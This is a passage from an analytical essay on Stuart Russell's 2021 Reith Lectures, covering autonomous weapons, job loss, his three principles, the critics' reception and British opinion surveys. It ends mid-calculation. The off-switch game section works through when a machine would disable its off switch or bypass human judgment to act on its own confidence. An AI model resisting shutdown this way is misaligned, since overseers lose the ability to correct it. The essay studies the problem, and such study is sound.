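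The lectures came too late to influence the National AI Strategy, which ministers had published in September. The Lords committee on extreme risks issued its report in the same month as the broadcasts, so any effect on British policy would have come later.

| Lecture | Recorded in | Broadcast | Main subject | Does the danger depend on misspecified objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Biggest Event in Human History | London | 1 December | Losing control of very capable machines | Yes |
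| AI in Warfare | Manchester | 8 December | Cheap weapons that choose their own targets | No |
| AI in the Economy | Edinburgh | 15 December | The loss of most jobs | No |
| AI: A Future for Humans | Newcastle | 22 December | How to keep control | Yes |

At most half the series was about misspecified objectives, because the two middle lectures were about harm from machines that do exactly what their owners want.

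### London: what success would mean

Russell gave the first lecture at the Alan Turing Institute, in the British Library. According to BBC Radio 4's *The Biggest Event in Human History*, he traced ideas about intelligence back to Aristotle and explained why he and Hawking had written that success in AI would be "the biggest event in human history", and perhaps the last. By success he meant general-purpose AI, which he said was still a long way off. The Day's *The most profound change in human history*, a news article for schools, reports that he said machines have no IQ because a search engine, for example, has a huge memory but cannot plan.

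He also described what people stood to gain. General-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, he said, according to a summary of all four lectures, World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. In his essay *If We Succeed*, published the following spring, Russell put a price on this. If "respectable" means the income of someone richer than 88 percent of Americans, world output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra income is worth

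(750 − 76) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 13,500 trillion dollars

today, provided it starts at once. Phasing it in over twenty years halves the figure. The sum is crude, but it explains why Russell put his effort into changing how people design AI. He thought that with so much to gain, the momentum behind the technology looked unstoppable.

Russell then made the misspecification argument. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), whose writer was in the audience, quotes him as saying that if people give a superintelligent machine the wrong objective, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose". He also returned to the comparison between companies and profit-maximising algorithms. He thought it silly to blame the companies, because people wrote the rules that companies follow and could change them.

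### Manchester: weapons that need no operator

Russell gave the second lecture on 3 November at the Whitworth Hall in Manchester. It was about lethal autonomous weapons, which locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. Such weapons were already available, according to the BBC's programme note, *AI in warfare* (2021), and Russell wanted a global system to control them.

By 2021, Russell had been campaigning against lethal autonomous weapons for eight years. He gives the history in his spring 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In February 2013, Human Rights Watch asked him to support a ban on "killer robots". Its staff feared that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell suggested starting with a rule for computer scientists: "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

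In 2015 Russell told diplomats at the UN's arms talks in Geneva that a weapon is autonomous in the same sense as a chess program, whose programmers write the code but do not choose the moves. Campaigners had been saying that these weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell thought a weapon was in some ways easier to build than a self-driving car, because an army would accept one that worked 80 percent of the time and could send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent.

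Russell's main argument was that autonomy removes the limit on how many drones an army can use at once, because they no longer need people to fly them. A flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill somebody at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. He concluded that these would become cheap weapons of mass destruction, which the great powers had every reason to keep out of other people's hands. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the Americans and British did not.

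That July, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a ban. In 2017 Russell and a team of filmmakers produced the short film *Slaughterbots* with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny killer drone on stage, and unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against the US Congress and university students. When Russell showed the film in Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily called it science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

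Earlier that year, a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu, a drone that can carry explosives. A 2021 UN report described Kargus in Libya that had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. Russell treats this as proof that fully autonomous weapons exist, but the words he quotes do not establish whether the drones chose their own targets. Although the current Kargu, which is the size of a dinner plate, falls well short of a million robots in a container, the ambassador's forecast already looked far too slow.

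The campaign against autonomous weapons was already under way when the lectures were broadcast. Russell had published two articles on the subject that summer, one in the Financial Times, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The Future of Life Institute released a second film at the start of December. More than 10 million people had watched it within weeks, according to Jones's *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), and one of the institute's campaigners appeared on several BBC programmes to coincide with Russell's lecture. Listeners could sign a petition for a treaty on these weapons, but they had no equivalent way to support Russell's argument about the objectives given to AI systems.

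### Arguments over the ban

American and British diplomats argued that autonomous weapons would protect civilians by aiming more accurately. Russell replied that they were assuming armies would use these weapons just as they use piloted drones. If a new weapon kills half as many bystanders per attack but is so cheap that armies attack ten times as often, five times as many bystanders will die. He came to think that the original campaign had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents, such as the child with the toy gun, because a swarm that never missed could still kill every man of fighting age in a city.

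Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist who has written a book on the ethics of autonomous weapons, was not convinced that they belong with weapons of mass destruction. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, he points out that people can use any weapon to kill indiscriminately, and asks how autonomous weapons differ from the automated ones that are already legal. Russell could answer the first point with his argument about numbers, since few other weapons let one person attack a million people individually. The question is harder to answer for large weapons. A robot submarine that picks its own targets may not differ much from a modern mine, and it would be too expensive to use by the million.

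Russell has considered a compromise that would treat the two cases differently. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, where they discussed prohibiting only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, was a precedent. Such a ban would prohibit swarms but let the great powers keep their robot tanks and submarines. Russell thought this better than nothing, but he feared it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager proposes non-proliferation, because the major powers will not give up a technology they consider militarily important. That might work for advanced weapons, but it would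 be much harder for small drones made from parts anybody can buy.

In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott of De Montfort University objects to the lecture as a whole. He complains that its title was about AI in warfare but Russell discussed only one kind of weapon, leaving out supply chains, maintenance and battle planning, where Scott expects armies to use AI most. By Scott's timing, Russell spoke for almost 43 minutes, 74 percent of the programme, while the three questioners with defence jobs had less than five minutes between them. That split is normal for a lecture, but Russell did leave out those subjects. Scott goes too far when he writes that Russell wants to stop all research in the field, because in his essay Russell accepts some military uses of AI, such as detecting surprise attacks.

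Two of those questioners came from the British defence establishment: an air commodore in the Ministry of Defence's Joint Forces Command, and the head of the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency. This is better evidence of access to officials than most of the evidence for Ord, but the case they heard was against autonomous weapons. Russell has also criticised the ministry's narrow definition of such weapons in oral evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. He said that by promising never to develop them, Britain was giving up only "weapons that may never exist". *Future Proof* made the same complaint, so it will be hard to tell who persuaded the ministry if it ever changes its definition.

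The lecture on weapons may have made the misspecification argument harder to follow. Russell had spent years telling people that the danger came from machines with the wrong objective, but an autonomous weapon is most dangerous when it has the objective its owner intends.

### Edinburgh: wider paintbrushes

In the third lecture, at Edinburgh University, Russell discussed how AI would affect work. Most economists had long dismissed the idea of "technological unemployment", a term that John Maynard Keynes made famous. Russell took it seriously and explained why with a paintbrush analogy that he also uses in *Human Compatible*. If the only brush were one hair wide, painting a house would take so long that nobody would pay for it, and there would be no house painters. Wider brushes make the job affordable and create work. But the number of houses is limited, so employment falls again as painting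 gets even faster. The numbers below are invented.

| Equipment | Hours to paint a house | Houses painted in a year | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush one hair wide | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow brush | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary brush | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One person with a team of robots | 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Better tools create jobs as long as the number of customers grows faster than the hours of work per house shrink. Economists who point to past job growth and people who fear future job losses may therefore both be right, about different rows of the table.

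Russell expected general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment". He accepted that there is a "wealth effect", in which people who save money on painting spend it on something else and so create jobs there, but he thought AI could do those new jobs too. The only near-term solution he knew of was redistribution. Prospect's writer thought it too simple to imagine robots replacing workers in an otherwise unchanged society, since cars and computers changed how people live in ways nobody had planned. That is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but it does not show that people will still be needed for work that machines can do better and more cheaply, except where customers want a human to do it.

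Nothing in this argument requires a badly chosen objective. The painting robots do what their owner asks, and the painters lose their jobs anyway.

### Newcastle: three principles

Russell returned to the control problem at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle. The European Union had once asked him whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could become real laws, as the World Socialist Movement reports. He considered them illogical and unworkable, and offered three design principles of his own:

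1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

The first principle leaves the machine with no interests of its own, not even in survival. The second makes it cautious, and the third gives it a way to improve. Russell counts almost anything people do as behaviour, including requests, commands and choosing to do nothing. He found familiar versions of the idea in menus, market research and democracy, according to BBC Radio 4's *AI*, the programme note for the lecture. A restaurant, for example, prints a menu because it does not know what its customers want.

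Assistance games turn the principles into mathematics. In the simplest one, a person and a robot share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences θ that the person might have, and updates it using Bayes's rule:

P(θ given the behaviour) ∝ P(the behaviour given θ) × P(θ)

The person knows the robot is watching, so she may act partly to teach it. For example, a cook might demonstrate a recipe slowly, and a robot that understood why would not conclude that she likes cooking slowly.

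For the principles to work, a machine must be uncertain about what people want and also expect them to give it useful information later, for example by switching it off. A machine that is uncertain but can never learn more is not safe, because it will average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective, just as in the standard model.

### Why the machine would leave the switch alone

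*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, sets out the general result behind the hotel example in the Quanta feature. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which she knows and the robot doesn't. If the robot bypasses her off switch and acts at once, the result is worth E[U] on average. If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it tells her its plan and waits, a rational person will stop it only when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

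Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is better whenever the action might be either good or bad. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
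- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, because she will block the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

A machine with a fixed objective, by contrast, has a reason to disable its off switch. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worth less than 10 on average. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the machine needs no survival instinct to reach this conclusion.

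The result also depends on the person having a reason for pressing the switch. If she decided by tossing a coin, the robot would learn nothing from her choice. Waiting would be worth half of 2, which is 1, so the robot would rather act.

### People who make mistakes

Real people are not perfectly rational. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, and waiting is worth

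0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5. At e = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and beyond that the robot does better by ignoring her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's best choice always depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, how reliably the person judges good actions, and how reliably she judges bad ones.

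A machine is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The difficulty is that the machine then decides whose judgment is too poor to follow.

In the original model, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows an action worth U is

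1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she is wrong 45 percent of the time about an action worth ±1, but only 12 percent of the time about one worth ±10. This favours deferring, because most of her mistakes are cheap. It is a reasonable assumption about choosing lunch. It may be the wrong way round for a plan by a superintelligent machine, where the decisions that matter most could also be the hardest for people to understand.

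Russell accepts that people are irrational and wants machines to model the way they actually think. If a machine assumed that people were perfectly rational, it would infer that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it has to allow for the fact that people cannot foresee every consequence of a move. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the machine with two unknowns, what people want and how they go wrong. The player may have wanted to win and blundered, or wanted to lose and played perfectly, and the loss alone doesn't show which. People can easily tell because they already know a lot about chess players, but designers would have to give the machine similar knowledge about everything else.

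### Machines that are sure of themselves

A machine that keeps learning about people will become more confident about what they want, and this weakens its reason to defer. In the example above, let p be the probability that the action is good, with p at least 0.5. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so the machine prefers to wait only when

e < 1 − p

In other words, it defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

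| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who is never wrong | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This is dangerous mainly when the machine is confident and wrong. If its confidence is justified, little harm follows, because a machine that knew what people wanted would do it. People would then have little use for the switch, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that they might still know something about the world that the machine does not.

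Suppose the true probability is 60 percent, but a bad prior leads the machine to estimate it at 99 percent. The person is wrong 5 percent of the time, so the machine rates her as less reliable than itself and acts without asking. Acting is worth 2, while waiting would have been worth 5.5. The loss is largest when the designers have made a mistake, which is the situation the off switch was meant for.

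A prior can also leave something out. Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever people do. If no set of preferences in the machine's prior includes caring about the colour of the sky, no protest will teach the machine that people care about it. Designers still have to try to list everything that matters, as in the original problem, but their task is easier. They only have to leave each possibility open, while in the standard model they have to get its value right.

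Russell offers a partial answer, citing work showing that a machine unsure of the value of some feature of the world will generally avoid changing it. For example, such a machine would leave the color of the sky alone even if it didn't know why people like it blue. He acknowledges that the proof that such a machine will not leave people worse off requires assumptions about its prior, including which possibilities the prior covers.

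Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. A machine that is too unsure keeps asking questions or does nothing, and it loses more usefulness the more actions it has to choose from. A company selling household robots would be under constant pressure to make them ask fewer questions.

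They also admit a gap in the model, which treats the person as the robot's only source of information. Suppose she is wrong 10 percent of the time, so that waiting for her decision has an expected value of 5. If the robot could disable the switch, investigate for itself and be wrong only 5 percent of the time, the expected value would be 5.5. A very capable machine might well have that option, and under the theorem it would have no reason to refuse it.

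There is also the practical problem of putting the prior into the machine. Russell expected AI to move away from deep learning during the 2020s, towards systems built on explicit logic and probability, where designers could write down a prior about human preferences. But the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, and it is not obvious where in such a system a designer would write one.

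### Whose preferences, and who would build it

The off-switch game has one person and one machine. Russell lists as open problems how a machine should choose between people and what it should do about preferences that are evil or change over time. These problems matter for the weapons in the second lecture, because a drone that always defers to its commander satisfies the theorem even though the people it attacks have no say in U.

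The principles also can't do any good unless companies adopt them. Russell told his Newcastle audience that businesses would have a strong financial interest in doing so, because a disaster would bring bad publicity and large payouts. He also recognised that companies want to be first to market, and called for codes of conduct. APC, an international network that works on internet rights, thought he was too optimistic about cooperation, given the rivalry between the United States and China.

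Russell was gloomier in *If We Succeed*. Someone malicious could remove the safeguards and release a badly designed system, and Russell had little hope of preventing this, given the world's record with malicious software. In *Dune* and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, people solve the problem by banning intelligent machines. Russell hoped for a less drastic solution but did not say what it would be.

Russell also worried that, even if AI worked as intended, machines might run civilisation so well that people forgot how to do it themselves, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Machines that understood human preferences might predict this and offer to do less. But Russell suspected that people would want to avoid the effort and would build machines that did a little more for them than was wise by the machines' own assessment.

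## Reception of the lectures and public opinion before ChatGPT

Radio critics enjoyed Russell's lectures, and a few academics argued with them. Most of the critics repeated a general warning or the social media example, and few explained why a machine's objective goes wrong. It is much harder to tell whether the wider public noticed. The British government was surveying attitudes to data and AI in the month of the broadcasts, but its samples were too small to detect the effect a radio series was likely to have.

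Before the broadcasts, Russell told the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones that his first drafts had been "much too pointy-headed", with too much about definitions of rationality. In the interview, BBC News' *Reith Lectures*, he said he wanted listeners to feel "a little bit of fear", as people should about the climate, so that they would act in time. When Cellan-Jones asked whether the world had reached a point of extreme danger, Russell said he thought so, because simple algorithms have large effects when billions of them are running and because general-purpose AI may well arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive or their children. Neither reason explains why a machine would do harm, so people who read only the interview got a general warning.

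### What the critics passed on

Leszkiewicz (2021) called the series "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying" in her New Statesman review, *This year's Reith Lectures ask*. Much of the review was about social media. She quoted Russell's claim that feeds had learned to modify users' minds to make them more predictable, and added that everybody had seen the results.

Russell was more careful soon afterwards on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast. In the transcript Pomeroy published in *The promises and perils of AI*, Russell said that nobody outside the companies really knows how feeds polarise people, because the companies keep the data to themselves. He described the data that researchers could analyse as suggestive but "not conclusive", and said the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". These qualifications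 did not reach readers of the New Statesman, and they were not in the sentences Leszkiewicz quoted from the lecture.

The columnist in The Herald was relieved to hear that general-purpose AI was a long way off, but was less reassured after hearing Russell's story about 1933. On 11 September that year, the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read his remarks in The Times and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said the problem had gone from impossible to "essentially solved" within a day. He overstated this, because Szilard did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction, and the first atomic bombs were twelve years away. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say something cannot be done, but it also suggests that people may have some years to prepare after the crucial idea.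 The columnist did not mention objectives.

The Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) came closer to Russell's reasoning. Discussing another Radio 4 series that week, about people looking for sperm donors online, it compared those who will do anything to get what they want with horror-film machines that pursue a programmed objective at the expense of everything else. Its real-life example was social media feeds that maximise clicks. This is recognisably Russell's idea, but the review blames single-mindedness, whereas Russell had told Pinker that a machine with a long list of goals can do the same harm if the list leaves something out.

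The Day, which writes for schools, invented a good example in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making money on the stock market buys shares in arms companies and starts a world war. But the article then gave pupils two positions to debate, and the one closer to Russell's was that people need to teach AI to think morally. Russell calls this the most common misunderstanding of his proposal. The World Socialist Movement used his phrase "standard model" and warned that a machine won't know if its objectives are "ill-considered". That wording suggests that more careful people could get the objectives right, which Russell denies.

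Russell used a short example on Radio Davos to explain why he denies it. Somebody asks a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The designers add oxygen to the objective, but the next reaction poisons the fish, so they add fish, and then they have to think about seaweed. People rarely have this trouble with one another because they know they don't know everything the other person cares about. If somebody sent to fetch a coffee in an expensive Paris hotel finds that it costs 13 euros, they will come back and ask whether to buy it. The podcast was a friendly setting, as one of the interviewers had worked with Russell at the Forum for years, but it gave him time to make the whole argument. *Rise of the machines* (Wright, 2022) summarised it that June for an AI ethics institute in Montreal.

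### Can a machine be generally intelligent without empathy?

The science writer Philip Ball published the most thorough response in Prospect on the day of the last broadcast. Ball accepted that machines can pursue the wrong objective, and gave a new example from Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist in Berlin, that works with quite ordinary software. A machine told to sell more of a company's IVF treatment might learn to encourage people to put off having children, because more of them would then need IVF. Rahwan said a human would have to be very villainous to think of this, but a machine could come across it without its builders ever knowing.

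Ball's doubts began with superintelligence. He quoted Pinker's objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that misreads its instructions. He wasn't sure that Pinker was right, but he thought the objection raised the question of what intelligence is. He asked whether a machine that cannot attune itself to what others want and need is really so smart. Russell had said that general-purpose AI would have all the knowledge and skills of the human race "and more besides". Ball thought this made the mind sound like a set of modules that a designer can add or leave out, and no known mind is like that. To get all human abilities, designers might have to reproduce more or less the whole human mind, including feeling, empathy and perhaps consciousness. A machine with only cold logic might be less versatile than a person.

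If Ball is right, the catastrophe Russell warned of is much less likely, because any machine general enough to outwit humanity would also feel for people. Mitchell had made a similar argument about common sense in 2019, and she too found a brilliant but ruthless machine implausible.

Russell gave several answers to this in interviews, some of them before Ball wrote. He told Pomeroy that a social media algorithm "doesn't know that human beings exist at all". It treats each person as a history of clicks, yet by his account it can still change what people believe. Algorithms that understood human psychology could do this far more effectively, so "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". Ball's question combines working out what other people want with caring whether they get it, but a successful con artist is very good at the first and does not do the second. A machine could likewise learn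 from examples what people want, without having any feelings.

However, Russell conceded part of Ball's point when he turned to jobs. He said people have an intrinsic advantage in work such as childcare because they have the same nervous systems as the people they look after. Somebody who has hit their own thumb with a hammer knows how it feels when it happens to someone else. If that advantage is real, a machine without feelings will be worse than people at some of the things people do, as Ball suspected. But this would not make the machine much safer, because planning a fraud or running a power grid does not depend on knowing how it feels to be jilted.

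Russell was less helpful on consciousness. In 2019 he told Danny Fortson of The Times that if somebody gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would return the money because he would have no idea where to start. This is a good reply to people who fear that machines will become conscious and hate them, but it doesn't address Ball's worry that general ability might require something like consciousness. If so, and nobody knows how to build it, general-purpose AI would be much further off than Russell thought.

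Since 2021, developers have built systems with a far wider range of skills than any available then, without first working out how to give a machine feelings. That counts against Ball's view, though not decisively. They trained these systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so the systems learned a great deal about what people want along with their other skills. This gives some support to the idea that general ability and an understanding of people come together, but it does not settle whether a machine will act on that understanding.

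### Why build one machine for everything?

Ball also asked why anybody would want such a machine. If it were conscious, people would owe it moral consideration, a burden he thought humanity could do without. He preferred the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people want tools from AI, not "ersatz humans". Russell had listed tasks that machines might do, including building bridges, cooking dinner for a hundred guests and teaching a child to read. Ball saw the appeal of each but asked, "why all in one general-purpose machine?"

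In an interview with BBC News, Russell imagined a town that needs a new school. The machines talk to the principal about the design, get the permits, send in the construction robots and finish within a week. Unlike cooking and bridge-building, the parts of a school project depend on one another, so people would have to coordinate separate tools, which would be slower and probably more expensive. The example suggests that a company that could sell one system for the whole job would have a strong reason to build it.

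Russell had been blunter with Fortson, calling it "completely false" that tools have no connection with general-purpose AI. He said Google's founders had wanted human-level AI from the start and used the search engine to fund it. Techniques also spread from one task to another, and Russell's example was LeCun's work on handwriting recognition in the 1990s. Fortson credits that work with also solving speech recognition, object recognition and translation. That gives LeCun too much credit, but researchers did later use related methods for all of these tasks.

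These are reasons to expect general machines, but Ball had asked whether people should want them, and on that question his argument is stronger. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays can do real harm if its designers choose the wrong objective, but it cannot hire people, move money or resist a doctor who stops using it. It is hard to keep to such tools when companies expect to earn more from general machines, and Ball did not propose a way to do so.

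He was also wary of Russell's three principles because they recalled Asimov's laws of robotics, and Asimov had mostly written stories about how the laws could go wrong. Russell told Pomeroy that the resemblance was partly a homage. Asimov's robots consult their laws when deciding what to do, whereas researchers use Russell's principles to decide what mathematical problem to set the machine. Russell added that a self-driving car could not leave the garage if it obeyed Asimov's first law, which forbids allowing a person to come to harm, because nobody can guarantee safety on a motorway. His principles avoid this mistake, but whether they will work, as Ball asked, depends on how well a machine can infer what people want from what they do.

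### Objections from universities

Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, emailed a humanities discussion list on the day of the first broadcast to object to Russell's definition of intelligence (*Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, 2021). Russell had defined human intelligence in the same way as a machine's, by how well actions can be expected to serve objectives, and had said that this definition was widely accepted in the 1950s. McCarty asked who had accepted it, since Russell gave no source, and thought it excluded many kinds of intelligence that people treasure. In his view, computer scientists had used an idea that suits machines to redefine human beings, and accepting this was a greater danger than any Russell had mentioned.

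Russell's warning does not depend on the half of the definition about people, because it requires only a machine that is good at achieving its objective. McCarty's complaint is more of a problem for the remedy. Russell wants machines to treat each person as having preferences, meaning a ranking of all possible futures. He admits that people do not know much of their own ranking. He has never tried durian, for instance, and can't say whether he would want a future in which he ate it every day. If some of what people value does not fit into a ranking, a machine built on his principles would leave it out, which is the fault he meant to fix.

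On the day of the third lecture, the AI researcher Adrian Hilton complained in the University of Surrey's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021) that Russell had assumed people would lose control. Hilton said designers must make humans the final arbiter whenever a decision involves human values. Russell wanted much the same thing and spent his last lecture, a week later, on how to achieve it. But somebody has to recognise which decisions involve human values. Choosing a catalyst for seawater looks like a question of chemistry until somebody considers its effect on oxygen. If designers must list such decisions in advance, they face the original problem of anticipating everything that matters, and if the machine picks them out, it must be able to detect what it may be missing.

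Scott objected mainly to the lecture on weapons, and he worried about the BBC's choice of speaker. He wrote that Reith lecturers help to shape opinion and that the invitation had made Russell the "de facto expert voice" on military AI. That is plausible for people who follow such debates, but Scott offered no evidence that the lecture had changed anyone's opinion.

### How many people could the lectures have reached?

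The BBC broadcast the lectures on Radio 4 and the World Service and put them online. An audience figure for the 2021 series is hard to find. Even a good one would show only how many people had the radio on, and some of them were presumably not listening closely.

An Ipsos survey for the World Economic Forum, which Pomeroy published with the podcast, gives some idea of public opinion around that time. It covered almost 20,000 people in 28 countries. Six in ten expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and a majority said it already made life easier in areas such as shopping and transport. Half trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies. People who gave these answers thought AI was important, but the questions were not about catastrophe or control.

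In Britain, the best series on public opinion is the tracker survey begun by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, between the survey's second and third waves.

| Wave | Date | Sample | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2021 | 4,250, plus 200 people who rarely use the internet | The month of the lectures |
| 2 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 4,320 | Six months after the lectures |
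| 3 | 11 to 23 August 2023 | 4,225 | Eight months after ChatGPT |
| 4 | Published December 2024 | Over 5,000 | Two years after ChatGPT |

There are several problems with using the first two waves to test whether the lectures had an effect. The first report, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey*, was mostly about how organisations use people's data, and respondents were broadly comfortable with that use. Some respondents may also have heard Russell before they answered, so their answers are not a reliable baseline.

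The samples were also too small. Suppose half the public gives a particular answer. Chance alone will often make two waves differ, and the difference has to exceed roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/4,250 + 0.25/4,320) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points, before it is likely to mean anything. Now suppose, generously, that one adult in twenty heard a lecture and that it made one in five of those listeners newly worried about AI. National opinion would move by 0.05 × 0.2, which is one percentage point. The lectures would have persuaded about half a million people, and the survey could easily have missed it. Even to make a one-point change stand out from chance, CDEI would have needed about 19,200 people in each wave.

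### Opinion after ChatGPT

CDEI reported that public awareness and knowledge of AI had increased by August 2023. People were also becoming more pessimistic about its impact on society, Mark Say wrote in *Survey shows mixed public attitudes towards data and AI*. According to *The tide is changing* (2023), CDEI used the same method in all three waves of its survey so that it could compare them. But it focused more on AI in the third wave, and its report, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, refers to the "recent explosion of generative AI into public view". The researchers were responding to ChatGPT and its rivals, and the public probably was too.

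UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* (2024) reports that in the next wave, 43% of respondents expected AI's overall impact on society to be positive and 33% negative, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The ten-point lead is well outside the margin of error, which is about 2.4 points for a difference of this kind, and it does not fit the idea that warnings made people steadily more afraid. Trendall's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024), published the same day, reported the same survey's conclusion that public perceptions were "dominated by concerns".

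Both headlines can be right, because somebody who expects AI to do more good than harm may still be worried about it. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that, on various subjects, people in Britain more often called AI a risk than an opportunity. The Tony Blair Institute's report of the same name, on the same research, found that even people with good personal experiences of AI were concerned about its effects on society. Comparing the Ipsos result with the government's 43% could make opinion appear to swing sharply when only the question had changed.

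The tracker's question about society also does not distinguish between the three levels of content. People might answer "negative" because they expect to lose their jobs, have seen faked videos, or think machines will pursue the wrong objectives. Only the last reason would be a sign that Russell's main argument had reached them. His third lecture was about job losses, but newspapers also covered the subject most weeks.

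### Why a rise in concern cannot be credited to a lecture

The tracker offers weak evidence that the media influence opinion. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that people's views of data have matched the stories about data they report noticing, and takes this as a sign that the stories shape the views. That is possible, but people who already distrust companies with their data are also more likely to notice and remember stories about leaks. A real leak could also produce both the story and the distrust. Even if the stories are the cause, a survey that asks about the media in general cannot measure the effect of four radio programmes.

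Counts of newspaper articles or web searches would help more with timing, because researchers can compile them weekly. A jump in searches for "Stuart Russell" in the first week of December 2021 would be good evidence that the lectures had attracted attention. A jump in articles about AI risk in 2023 would be very weak evidence of the lectures' influence, since journalists were by then writing about ChatGPT and often interviewed people such as Russell because of it.

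To measure how much the lectures persuaded people, researchers would need an experiment like those on social media feeds. They could randomly assign some people to hear Russell's first lecture and others to hear a Reith Lecture on a different subject, then ask everyone some months later why AI might be dangerous. The answers would show whether listeners remembered the misspecification argument or only that AI was something to fear. But researchers can no longer run that experiment on people who have never heard of ChatGPT, so it could not show how the lectures affected listeners in 2021.

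A lecture can also affect policy without changing public opinion, if a few officials hear it. The tracker's second wave surveyed one in 12,500 of Britain's roughly 54 million adults. If 300 people in government were working on AI policy at the time, the sample would probably have included none of them.

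## The United Nations, the European Union and the United States, 2020–2022

The clearest link outside Britain between these authors and an official document is Toby Ord's six-page article on existential risk, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published in its annual Human Development Report in December 2020. Only one sentence of the article mentions AI, and that sentence also covers nanotechnology.

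Over the next two years, the UN took up much of what Ord said about existential risk in general but very little of what he and Russell said about AI. The European Union went further on AI and wrote rules for general-purpose models into law, but campaigners had argued for those rules mostly on grounds unrelated to misspecified objectives. In the United States, any link to the three authors is hard to establish.

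### Ord's six pages for the UNDP

Ord's article in UNDP's *The next frontier* (2020) compares natural risks, such as asteroids, with those that people have created. He uses humanity's survival so far to put a ceiling on the natural ones. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction in each century is p, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. To be 99.9 percent confident of a ceiling, one finds the p that would make such a long run of luck a one in a thousand event:

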